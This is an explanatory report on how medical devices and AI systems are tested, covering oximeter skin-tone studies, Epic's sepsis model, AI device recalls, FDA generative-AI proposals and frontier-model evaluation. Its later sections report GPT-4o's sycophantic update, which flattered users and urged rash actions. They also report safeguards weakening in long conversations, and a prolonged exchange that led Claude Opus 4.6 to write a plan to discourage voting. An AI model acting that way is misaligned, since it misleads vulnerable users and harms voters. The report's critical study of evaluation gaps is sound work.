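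The FDA itself had originally proposed 24 participants, and it put that number to an advisory panel in February 2024, according to the minutes of its *Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel Meeting* (2024). Gene Pennello, presenting the agency's statistical approach, explained that 24 people were enough to evaluate a device with an expected error of 2.5 points or less. Karla Ballman, a biostatistician at the Mayo Clinic, pointed out that a study with enough people overall might still have too few in each category if each had only six. Jeffrey Feldman, an anesthesiologist, also thought that subgroups of six to nine seemed small.

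*Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that two manufacturers' groups, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), called the new number, 150, arbitrary. They wanted the FDA to adopt the coming ISO standard, which recommends 24. MDMA said the agency had based its figure on data from a device of borderline quality. Both groups warned that testing laboratories couldn't handle such large studies for the whole US market, which could cause shortages. AdvaMed added that makers of home oximeters might sell them as "wellness" products, which the FDA doesn't review.

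The manufacturers are right that the necessary sample size depends on the device. If errors in the calculation above varied half as much from person to person, 24 participants would give nearly as narrow an interval as 150 do. The FDA draft partly allows for this by suggesting studies that adjust their size as data come in. But a company doesn't know in advance how consistent its device will be across skin tones, and 24 people are too few to find out reliably. The warning about wellness products is a stronger objection, because a stricter test doesn't protect people who buy an untested device instead.

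The error limits are as disputed as the number of participants. At the 2024 meeting, Pennello acknowledged that the 1.5- and 3.5-point limits reflected what a study of 24 people could detect. His colleague Dr. Hendrix said they also reflected clinical relevance and what current technology could achieve. Naresh Punjabi, a lung specialist, worried about the 3.5-point limit because doctors diagnose some sleep disorders from an oxygen drop of just 3 points. The draft increased the number of participants more than sixfold but kept both limits, although a larger study could support tighter ones.

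Martin and colleagues think the 1.5-point limit may also be too loose, because it is at the upper end of the gaps they measured, and those gaps came with large differences in how often oximeters missed low oxygen. Stephen Barker, chief science officer at the manufacturer Masimo, proposed a stricter limit of 2 points for overall error. The anesthesiologist Julian Goldman, however, asked whether tougher criteria would make cheap oximeters scarce in an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

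Opinions also differ on what to tell buyers about the results. The draft's suggested label would state that a device performs comparably across skin tones. Abrams wants the label to give the measured difference between very light and very dark skin, and the numbers of people and readings behind it. The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, wants labels to disclose any group in which a device has proved inaccurate. Publishing the numbers would let a hospital apply a stricter limit than whichever one the FDA chooses.

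The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had made finalizing it a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year, to be done if resources permit.

### Combined subgroups

A device can pass separate checks for two characteristics and still fail people who have both. In the low-blood-flow study described earlier, oximeters missed about a fifth of low-oxygen cases in people with both dark skin and weak circulation. The miss rate would be lower if averaged over everyone with dark skin, which includes people with good circulation, or over everyone with weak circulation, which includes people with light skin.

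Such groups are small. If a quarter of participants have dark skin, a tenth have weak circulation and the two traits are unrelated, about four people in a study of 150 will have both, and a study of 24 will probably include no one who does. Healthy volunteers are also less likely than hospital patients to have weak circulation, and some studies allow staff to warm participants' hands to improve it.

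A company also cannot test every combination of traits. Three skin-tone groups, two sexes, three age bands and two levels of blood flow make 36 combinations, so a study of 150 people would have about four in each. Testers have to choose, and a sensible basis is a physical reason to expect trouble. Skin tone and circulation both affect the light signal an oximeter uses to calculate its reading, so this combination should be near the top of the list.

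Tamorah Lewis, a pediatrician on the 2024 panel, asked about this interaction. According to the minutes, FDA staff described experiments that cooled one side of the body or used a simulator to weaken the signal, but said both methods were complex and not yet validated. In its 2025 draft, the FDA asks companies to report the range of pulse strength among their volunteers, but it still accepts a bench test as support for a claim that a device works at low blood flow.

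### Subgroups nobody labeled

Testers can at least think of skin tone and circulation and measure them. Other subsets of the data go unrecognized, including some in which a system does unusually badly. Researchers call this hidden stratification. Such subsets arise easily in medical images, which contain many details that no one records.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for such groups with an algorithm. They trained an AI model to recognize an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. The search for subgroups then had three steps:

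1. A separate, general-purpose image model converted each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its visual features.
2. A clustering algorithm grouped X-rays with similar features and similar predictions from the heart model. The researchers fitted it on one set of images and applied it to another.
3. The researchers measured the heart model's performance in each of the 15 resulting groups, then checked which recorded characteristics were unusually common there.

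Accuracy was 87% overall. It ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information, such as age, sex, race and other illnesses, and from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups. Three of the discovered groups show different kinds of failure:

| Group | Accuracy | Enlarged hearts found | Other cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 87% | 47% | 94% |
| Associated with men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 95% |
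| Mostly positive predictions, no other clear link | 61% | 98% | 2% |
| Associated with pacemakers, among other traits | 76% | 77% | 76% |

The model's accuracy on the first of these groups is above the average, so the group would pass any check based on accuracy alone. But the model found only about one in ten of the group's enlarged hearts. These were uncommon, so the model could miss nearly all of them and still be right most of the time. As with the oximeters, the choice of measure hid the failure even after the researchers had separated out the right group.

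The group with 61% accuracy is a less impressive finding because the algorithm uses the heart model's predictions to form the groups. It can easily put many positive predictions together, and such a group will almost inevitably have few missed cases and many false alarms. The group's low accuracy is real, but the contrast with ordinary subgroups, such as those based on age or sex, is partly a product of the method.

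The researchers also tested the method on known subgroups, which they created by adding two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Both marks were linked to the diagnosis in the training data. Without any information about the marks, the algorithm separated the images with neither mark, either one, or both. An analysis that grouped the images by only one mark missed the much larger gaps that the other caused. This is good evidence that the method can find subgroups defined by a combination of features, although the marks were deliberately strong and real differences may be subtler.

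Finding a group doesn't necessarily explain it, since several of the 15 had no clear link to anything in the records. The groups also changed when the researchers switched to an image model trained on medical data. Bissoto and colleagues suggest having specialists look at the images in a poorly performing group, and sending similar cases to a doctor in the meantime. They also retrained the heart model to do better on the pacemaker group. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the table's last two columns) on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but there were only 200 such images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

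### The problem of false alarms

A common objection to checking many subgroups is that one will eventually look bad by chance. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a device works equally well for everyone and a tester makes 20 independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company could waste months on a problem that doesn't exist, or put a misleading warning on a good product.

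The simplest remedy is to choose a few subgroups before seeing the data, based on a known mechanism or earlier reports. Oximeter testers, for example, could choose subgroups by skin tone. This limits the number of comparisons and prevents testers from picking out whichever group looks worst, but it can't reveal a failure in a group that nobody suspected.

For longer lists of comparisons, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* combined over 10,000 data points from nine studies of one device. It made four comparisons, so each needed a p-value below 0.0125. The p-value for the full range of saturations was below 0.05 but not below 0.0125, so the researchers did not count that result as significant. A gap of 0.28 points between dark and light skin at saturations of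 70–80% did meet the stricter threshold, but it is too small to matter much to a patient.

The correction's stricter threshold also makes real failures easier to miss. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of comparisons. The largest p-value within its threshold counts as a finding, and so does every smaller one. With p-values of 0.005, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, Bonferroni keeps only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first three. Bissoto and colleagues used Bonferroni to decide which groups performed differently and Benjamini–Hochberg to decide which characteristics were associated with each group. They also left out significant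 but weak associations.

Where feasible, the best remedy is to test a suspicious subgroup again on new cases. The tester then has one hypothesis instead of 20, so a chance result has only about a 5% probability of appearing again. The second test can be small because all its cases can come from that subgroup. For a safety check, a lenient first search followed by a strict second test usually makes more sense than a harsh correction at the start, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a missed failure may injure patients.

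The false-alarm objection is weaker against rules like the FDA's draft, which require a company to show that the gap between groups is small. Under such a rule, a device with an inconclusive result fails. Because a device must meet every criterion, adding criteria raises the risk that a good device fails but doesn't make it easier for a bad one to pass by luck. A good device with an 80% chance of meeting each of three independent criteria will meet all three only about half the time, so a regulator that adds subgroup criteria also needs to ask for larger studies.

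## Whether a test result travels: AI-enabled medical devices

Even if a test includes enough people from every important subgroup, its result may hold only for the hospitals, equipment and months in which it took place. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places and times. AI products that interpret medical images or patient records are especially sensitive to changes in setting, because they depend on how a hospital takes its scans and keeps its records as well as on its patients. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that performance can shift even within one hospital, as its patients change over the years or it replaces a scanner.

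### Three kinds of test

Developers usually start with held-out data. They collect records from one or more hospitals, train the model on some and test it on the rest. This shows whether the model has merely memorized its training cases, but it can't reveal a flaw shared by the whole collection. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model can score well on held-out images by recognizing the machine.

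Testing on another hospital's data can expose that kind of shortcut, along with differences in patients, equipment and record-keeping. But these tests normally use completed records, so researchers can give the model information that would have arrived too late to help, and they can't find out what a nurse would have done with the result. Success at one outside hospital is also weak evidence that the model will work at another.

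In a prospective test, the model runs on patients as they arrive, before anyone knows the outcome. In silent testing, also called shadow deployment, staff don't see the output, and the study measures accuracy under live conditions. When staff do see it, researchers can also measure whether they act on it, and a randomized trial can show whether patients do better. But accuracy is then harder to measure, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents the illness. The results also apply only to the product version and hospitals tested, and a small trial will miss rare failures.

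According to Mondaq's *FDA Continues Focus on AI Fronts*, the FDA noted that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behavior in real use.

How common the condition is also matters, as in the oximeter comparisons. If a model flags 60% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who don't, about 31% of its alerts are correct in a hospital where 7% of patients have the disease, but only about 11% are correct in a hospital where 2% have it.

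### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic supplied the model as part of its hospital software, without FDA clearance, so its history shows a gap in validation rather than a mistake by the regulator.

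Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic used more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, dating from 2013 to 2015, for its sepsis model. Researchers usually grade such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

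Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and his colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It issued alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. To see how often the alerts gave doctors new information, the team also checked the treatment of the 843 patients with sepsis the model flagged, and found that only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

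Singh traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. The company had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognized, at the time they recognized it. It also used antibiotic orders as an input. Testing on held-out data could not have revealed these problems, because the held-out cases were labeled the same way. Singh thought Epic had correctly answered a question that was of little use to doctors.

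A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital isolated the effect of timing. The researchers changed only which of the model's scores they counted, as University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains:

| Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| Entire hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

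A doctor who orders a blood culture, which is a test for infection, already suspects a problem. Before that order, the model was barely better than guessing. When every score was counted, it did better at Michigan than Epic had reported, so the move to a new hospital is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor result in 2021. The bigger mismatch was between when Epic had measured accuracy and when a doctor needs a warning.

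The hospital also mattered. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that AUCs in external tests of the first model ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Those hospitals particularly need a good warning system.

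Epic released a second version in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) that it had started work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and had switched to Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic had also begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

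The new version has performed much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated scores the model produced in live operation during 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Counting only scores from before a clinician showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered the AUC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The researchers found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was in each group.

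Each hospital would still have to set its own alert threshold before using the model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site would need a threshold score of 14 and another 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The study also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan because those patients became ill within an hour of arriving, before they had the blood count the model needs for a reliable prediction.

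The accuracy figures are also in some doubt. Sepsis-3 cases in the study had to include a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the switch, so this effect was probably small. Every site had trained the model on its own data first, so the results don't apply to a hospital that skips that step. As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

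Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a tool helps patients. In a randomized study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, emergency patients whose caregivers saw Epic's warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital than patients who got usual care. The study appeared before Epic released the second version, so even the much-criticized first model seems to have been able to do some good in an emergency department whose staff were organized to respond to it. However, the study covered only one department, while Singh's criticism concerned patients throughout a hospital.

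### What companies have shown for authorized devices

FDA authorization does not guarantee that a company has tested an AI device prospectively. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of FDA documents, a trial registry and medical journals for evidence about every AI-enabled device authorized by December 5, 2025. The search found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%), although the paper's own table lists four of those 34 as retrospective. Twelve devices had posted results. Just three had trials that mainly measured something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, and only three of those had a registered trial.

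These figures cover only public, registered evidence, so the true amount of testing is greater. Windecker and colleagues instead examined the FDA's published summaries for 903 devices authorized by August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there was none for 218 (24%) and didn't specify for 180 (20%). Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomization and 12 were randomized. The summaries gave no design for the rest. At least 53 studies were therefore prospective, in a smaller and earlier group of devices, so the search that found 34 must have missed some, but prospective testing is uncommon by either count.

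Subgroup reporting is even less common. Of the 505 clinical studies, 29% had data by sex and 23% by age. An analysis of 691 devices, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found participants' demographic characteristics in the summaries of only 31 (4.5%). In 13 of those 31, fewer than a fifth of participants belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. Abulibdeh and colleagues found subgroup analyses in nine of the 34 trials they reviewed. Three of the trials reported on race or ethnicity, and none on language. About three-quarters had fewer than 500 participants, which would leave little statistical power to detect a subgroup failure even if the researchers had looked for one. As with oximeters, the FDA may have seen more data than the public summaries show.

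### Recalls of AI devices

If weak testing lets faulty products through, poorly tested devices should be recalled more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with FDA recall records and found that companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). Many of the 60 were recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The 43% is a share of recalls, and about 97% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year.

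The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after the researchers adjusted for clearance year, medical specialty and type of company. They did not adjust for whether the product included hardware, which could matter a great deal because an AI-equipped scanner can be recalled for a faulty motor, and its maker may have gotten its software cleared on the basis of engineering tests alone.

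A larger statistical model did take hardware into account. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices as Windecker's team, of which companies had recalled 43. The raw recall rates suggest that clinical studies make a difference:

| Clinical study in FDA summary | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
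| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Stated that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not specified | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

But products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone. After adjustment for this and more than 30 other characteristics, devices whose summaries didn't specify whether there had been a study had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall at any given time than devices that had one (hazard ratio 1.39). The 95% credible interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a slightly lower risk, no effect, or a risk more than three times as high.

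Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe the missing information as associated with more recalls. They had decided to accept an association whenever the model gave at least an 80% probability that the risk was higher, which is a lenient standard. The study may also understate a real effect. Its statistical method pulls weak associations toward zero, and it adjusted for problems reported after sale, which may be how poor testing leads to a recall. The study included only 43 recalled devices, too few to settle whether missing information is associated with more recalls.

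The two studies also draw on largely the same devices, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Recalls are an incomplete measure because Lee's team could not count software updates that companies didn't label as recalls.

### The case against requiring more trials

Many authorized AI products are fairly low-risk aids. They may sharpen an image, measure an organ or move an urgent scan to the top of a radiologist's list, and a trained person still reads the scan. It would be unreasonable to expect each of them to show an effect on deaths. If a tool reduced mortality from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need roughly 73,000 patients in each group for a good chance of detecting it. Abulibdeh and colleagues want outcome trials after clearance with at least 2,000 patients, which is far too few to detect an effect that small. They also did not sort the 1,357 devices by risk class or by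 how much a doctor supervises them, so their figure of three doesn't show how many devices needed an outcome trial.

Large trials are slow as well. Researchers have to fit them into the routines of several hospitals with different record systems, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the version of a tool being tested may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. Meanwhile, patients who would benefit from the tool go without it.

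These are good reasons not to demand an outcome trial for every device. They are much weaker reasons to skip a test on another hospital's data or to leave out results by age and sex, since a company can use existing records to run that test and report those results in far less time than a trial takes. A product described as an aid can still cause harm. Epic's model only advised doctors, but a hospital that relied on it to find sepsis would have missed most cases. A sensible rule would require more evidence the more staff depend on the output and the more harm an error could do.

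### The FDA's paper on generative AI

The FDA is considering such an approach for generative AI, which produces new text or images and includes the large language models behind chatbots. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither a rule nor draft guidance. MedTech Dive reported the following month that no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way, so the agency can still settle its approach before many products arrive.

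The paper proposes judging risk on two axes. The first is what the software does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of this axis as giving information without directing an action, directing an action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A program that summarizes a patient's history for a doctor would usually rank low on the first axis, and one that adjusts insulin doses by itself would rank high on both.

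Testing before sale would have two stages, loosely modeled on how doctors train and qualify. The company would first run benchmarks of clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safety and how well performance generalizes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* specifies that these tests would use the same configuration the company deploys. The company would choose the scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

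The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check the device under real or realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, the company might run it on past patients' data, deploy it in shadow mode, test it with people playing patients, have clinicians review its work on real cases, or carry out a prospective study. The FDA does not suggest that every device would need a prospective study.

The second stage exists because benchmarks can miss problems with users, workflow and patient populations. The sepsis model illustrates one such problem. A device could score well on a benchmark of written-up cases by following the doctor's suspicions, because those cases already include the tests the doctor thought to order. Shadow deployment would expose this, because the device would have only the information in the record at each moment.

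The FDA accepts that no company can test everything. DHInsights quotes the paper as saying it may be "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", just as medical schools can't examine a student on every possible case. The comparison is only partly fair, because medical schools have seen how generations of graduates performed after passing their exams. Nobody has that kind of record for generative devices, so a benchmark score is harder to interpret than an exam grade.

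Many of these devices will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built and the device maker adapted. The FDA would evaluate the finished device and not the foundation model alone. It suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily file technical information with the agency for device makers to cite with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

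A developer can also update its foundation model after the device maker finishes testing, so the tested configuration no longer exists. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if devices were monitored more closely afterward.

Early responses from lawyers and regulatory specialists, who often advise manufacturers, mostly fault the paper for what it leaves open. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) objects that the FDA paper doesn't explain which software counts as a medical device. The FDA paper also doesn't specify how the two axes relate to the existing Classes I to III, or how much evidence each combination of activity and consequence would require, so a company could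 locate its product on the grid and still not know what to test.

Lenz raises the more basic problem of how to set a pass mark for a device whose answers vary and that may change continuously. She says the FDA should arguably have dealt with this before discussing risk and test methods. Without a pass mark, even a well-designed sequence of tests can't show whether a device is good enough. She also expects sample sizes to be hard to choose, and doubts that "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" add much to the established terms verification and validation. She notes that the FDA has previously offered something similar to the proposed trade between testing and monitoring, but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

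The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. Covington says formal policy could take years, noting that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its action plan in 2021, but key guidance only several years later.

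## What it would mean to cover the uses of a frontier model

The maker of a generative AI device can't test every input, but it can work from a stated intended use. A frontier model sold as a general assistant has no such boundary. The same model may debug a bank's software and advise a teenager who has stopped eating. Risk management standards call for a company to define what its system is for, then consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe this task as an unsolved problem for frontier models, whose abilities depend on the prompt, the connected tools and the products built around them. They add that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

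Covering a model's uses is a large task even within one field. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, considers only health and still describes the number of interactions to evaluate as "factorially infinite".

### The evaluation population of a general-purpose model

The evaluation population for an oximeter is mainly a set of people, while for a frontier model it is a set of interactions, each with a user, a request, a history and a particular version of the system. Six dimensions capture much of the variation among these interactions. The values below are examples, and a real list would be longer.

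| Dimension | Five example values |
|---|---|
| Task | Looking up facts; writing; programming; personal advice; working alone on a computer |
| Language and dialect | Standard American English; a regional dialect; Spanish; Swahili; two languages mixed |
| User vulnerability | No known vulnerability; child; emotional crisis; serious illness; limited literacy |
| Conversation length | 1 message; 2–10; 11–50; 51–200; over 200 |
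| Tools and permissions | None; web search; reading files; changing files; sending messages or money |
| Tested configuration | Consumer app; voice mode; developer interface; another company's product; safeguards off |

User vulnerability affects how much harm a bad answer does, and tools determine whether a mistake stays on the screen or deletes someone's files.

Six dimensions with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure. Doing this for every combination would take about 4.7 million conversations. At ten minutes per conversation, an expert would need about 390 years of full-time work to grade them all.

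AI graders are much faster than human experts, so Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues use them to grade large numbers of conversations and check their grades against those of experts. They prefer a grader from a different model family than the model under test, which is sensible because a closely related grader may make the same mistakes. Even millions of graded conversations would provide evidence only about the behavior being graded. For example, a test of whether medical answers are accurate doesn't show whether a frightened patient can understand them.

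### Ways to reduce the load

Testers can weight combinations by risk. If w(i) is again the share of use of kind i, f(i) the failure rate there and s(i) the harm from a typical failure, the expected harm per interaction is the sum of w(i) × f(i) × s(i). Testers don't know f(i) in advance, so they can start by ranking the kinds by w(i) × s(i). Suppose formatting tables makes up 10% of use and a mistake does 1 unit of harm, while questions about a possible heart attack make up 0.01% and a mistake does 10,000 units. The products are 0.1 and 1, so the heart attack questions rank higher although they are a thousand times rarer.

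Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues do something similar with "critical user journeys", which describe a type of user, a goal and the steps toward it. For a member of the public checking symptoms, their main safety concern is that the model won't flag a sign that calls for urgent care, though they also want to avoid causing needless anxiety with alarming answers. Their journeys include common misuse, such as relying on a product for something it isn't meant to do. People have to guess the severities in any such ranking, and it gives no weight to dangers nobody has imagined.

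Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, needs less foresight. Testers make sure that every pair of values from different dimensions appears together in at least one test, rather than trying every combination. Six dimensions with five values each form 15 pairs of dimensions, and each of those has 25 pairs of values, for 375 in all. One test covers 15 of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and 25 are enough. Testers can construct them by numbering the values in each dimension from 0 to 4. For each of the 25 choices of two numbers a and b, one test uses a and b for the first two dimensions and a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b for the other four, keeping only the remainder after division by 5.

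If testers hold 300 conversations for each of the 25 combinations, they need 7,500 conversations instead of 4.7 million. This design would catch a failure that requires two characteristics, like the oximeters' trouble with dark skin and weak blood flow. It is poor at finding failures that require three, because the 25 tests contain only 500 of the 2,500 three-way combinations of values. A failure that occurs only when, say, a child asks for personal advice in a very long conversation has an 80% chance of not being in the test. Covering all the three-way combinations takes at least 125 tests. Pairwise testing also treats every value as equally important, so testers have to add cases where the stakes are high.

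Usage data can show which combinations people produce in practice. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. About 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

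Such figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations in the app on Election Day were about elections or voting. An evaluation that covered everything except elections would have covered over 99% of conversations in the sampled week but less than 95% of US conversations on Election Day, without any change to the model or the test. A sample from a consumer app also leaves out what businesses do through the developer interface. It can't show how people will use abilities that only the next model has, and a conversation may contain no sign that the user is 13 or seriously ill.

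### GPT-4o and the behavior nobody measured

A developer can test a common kind of use thoroughly and still miss a failure in it. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

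OpenAI did test the model before release. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff ran automated evaluations of mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and staff also checked answers about suicide and health. In-house experts spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The AI newsletter Interconnects estimated that this amounts to hundreds of signals to check before a release.

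OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't include a sycophancy test. It weighed the testers' vague unease against the good scores and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

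A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Someone who is about to quit a job in anger may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages it, and the test would count that in the model's favor. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which likely made the model more agreeable. Several changes in the update had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Similarly, the X-ray model's overall accuracy did not show that it was missing enlarged hearts.

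Experts must often feel that a new model is a bit odd when nothing is wrong with it, so it is easier to side with the expert testers in hindsight than it was before the release. A company that held back every such model would release very little. A better response to a vague warning is to delay the release briefly and run a second test aimed at the suspicion. Here, staff could have written a few hundred conversations in which the user was plainly wrong or about to do something rash, and compared how often the old and new versions went along with the user.

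OpenAI rolled the update back within days. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavior problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model first. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year earlier, and that it hadn't made this use a primary focus. Any risk ranking based on the previous year's use would have underweighted it.

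### Long conversations and other languages

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Later that year, it acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

Conversation length would matter even if the safeguards stayed equally strong. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of including a harmful one. If the safeguards weaken over the conversation, so that the chance per reply rises steadily from 0.1% to 1%, that chance is about 67%. A test made up of single questions would give the same result in both cases.

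Long conversations are also hard to test. A developer can't just replay old transcripts, because once the new model gives a different answer, the user's next message may no longer make sense. Testers need people, or a second AI model playing the user, to continue the conversation. Simulated users may be more patient or coherent than a real person in distress. The problem remained in October 2026, when *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that a prolonged exchange had led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write a plan for discouraging Americans from voting.

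Language is easier to vary, since testers can translate the same requests. National AI institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan and the UK, jointly tested two openly available models this way in ten languages and found that the safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The reliability of the AI graders varied too. A developer that uses an AI grader to test a language its staff don't speak may therefore not be able to tell whether the model or the grader has failed.

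In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It covers five languages in text and speech, and its questions reflect how real users ask. This is broader than an English text benchmark, but it tests only one behavior. Good results in Spanish, for example, wouldn't show that a model gives Spanish speakers correct medical or voting information.

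### Voting answers before the 2026 midterms

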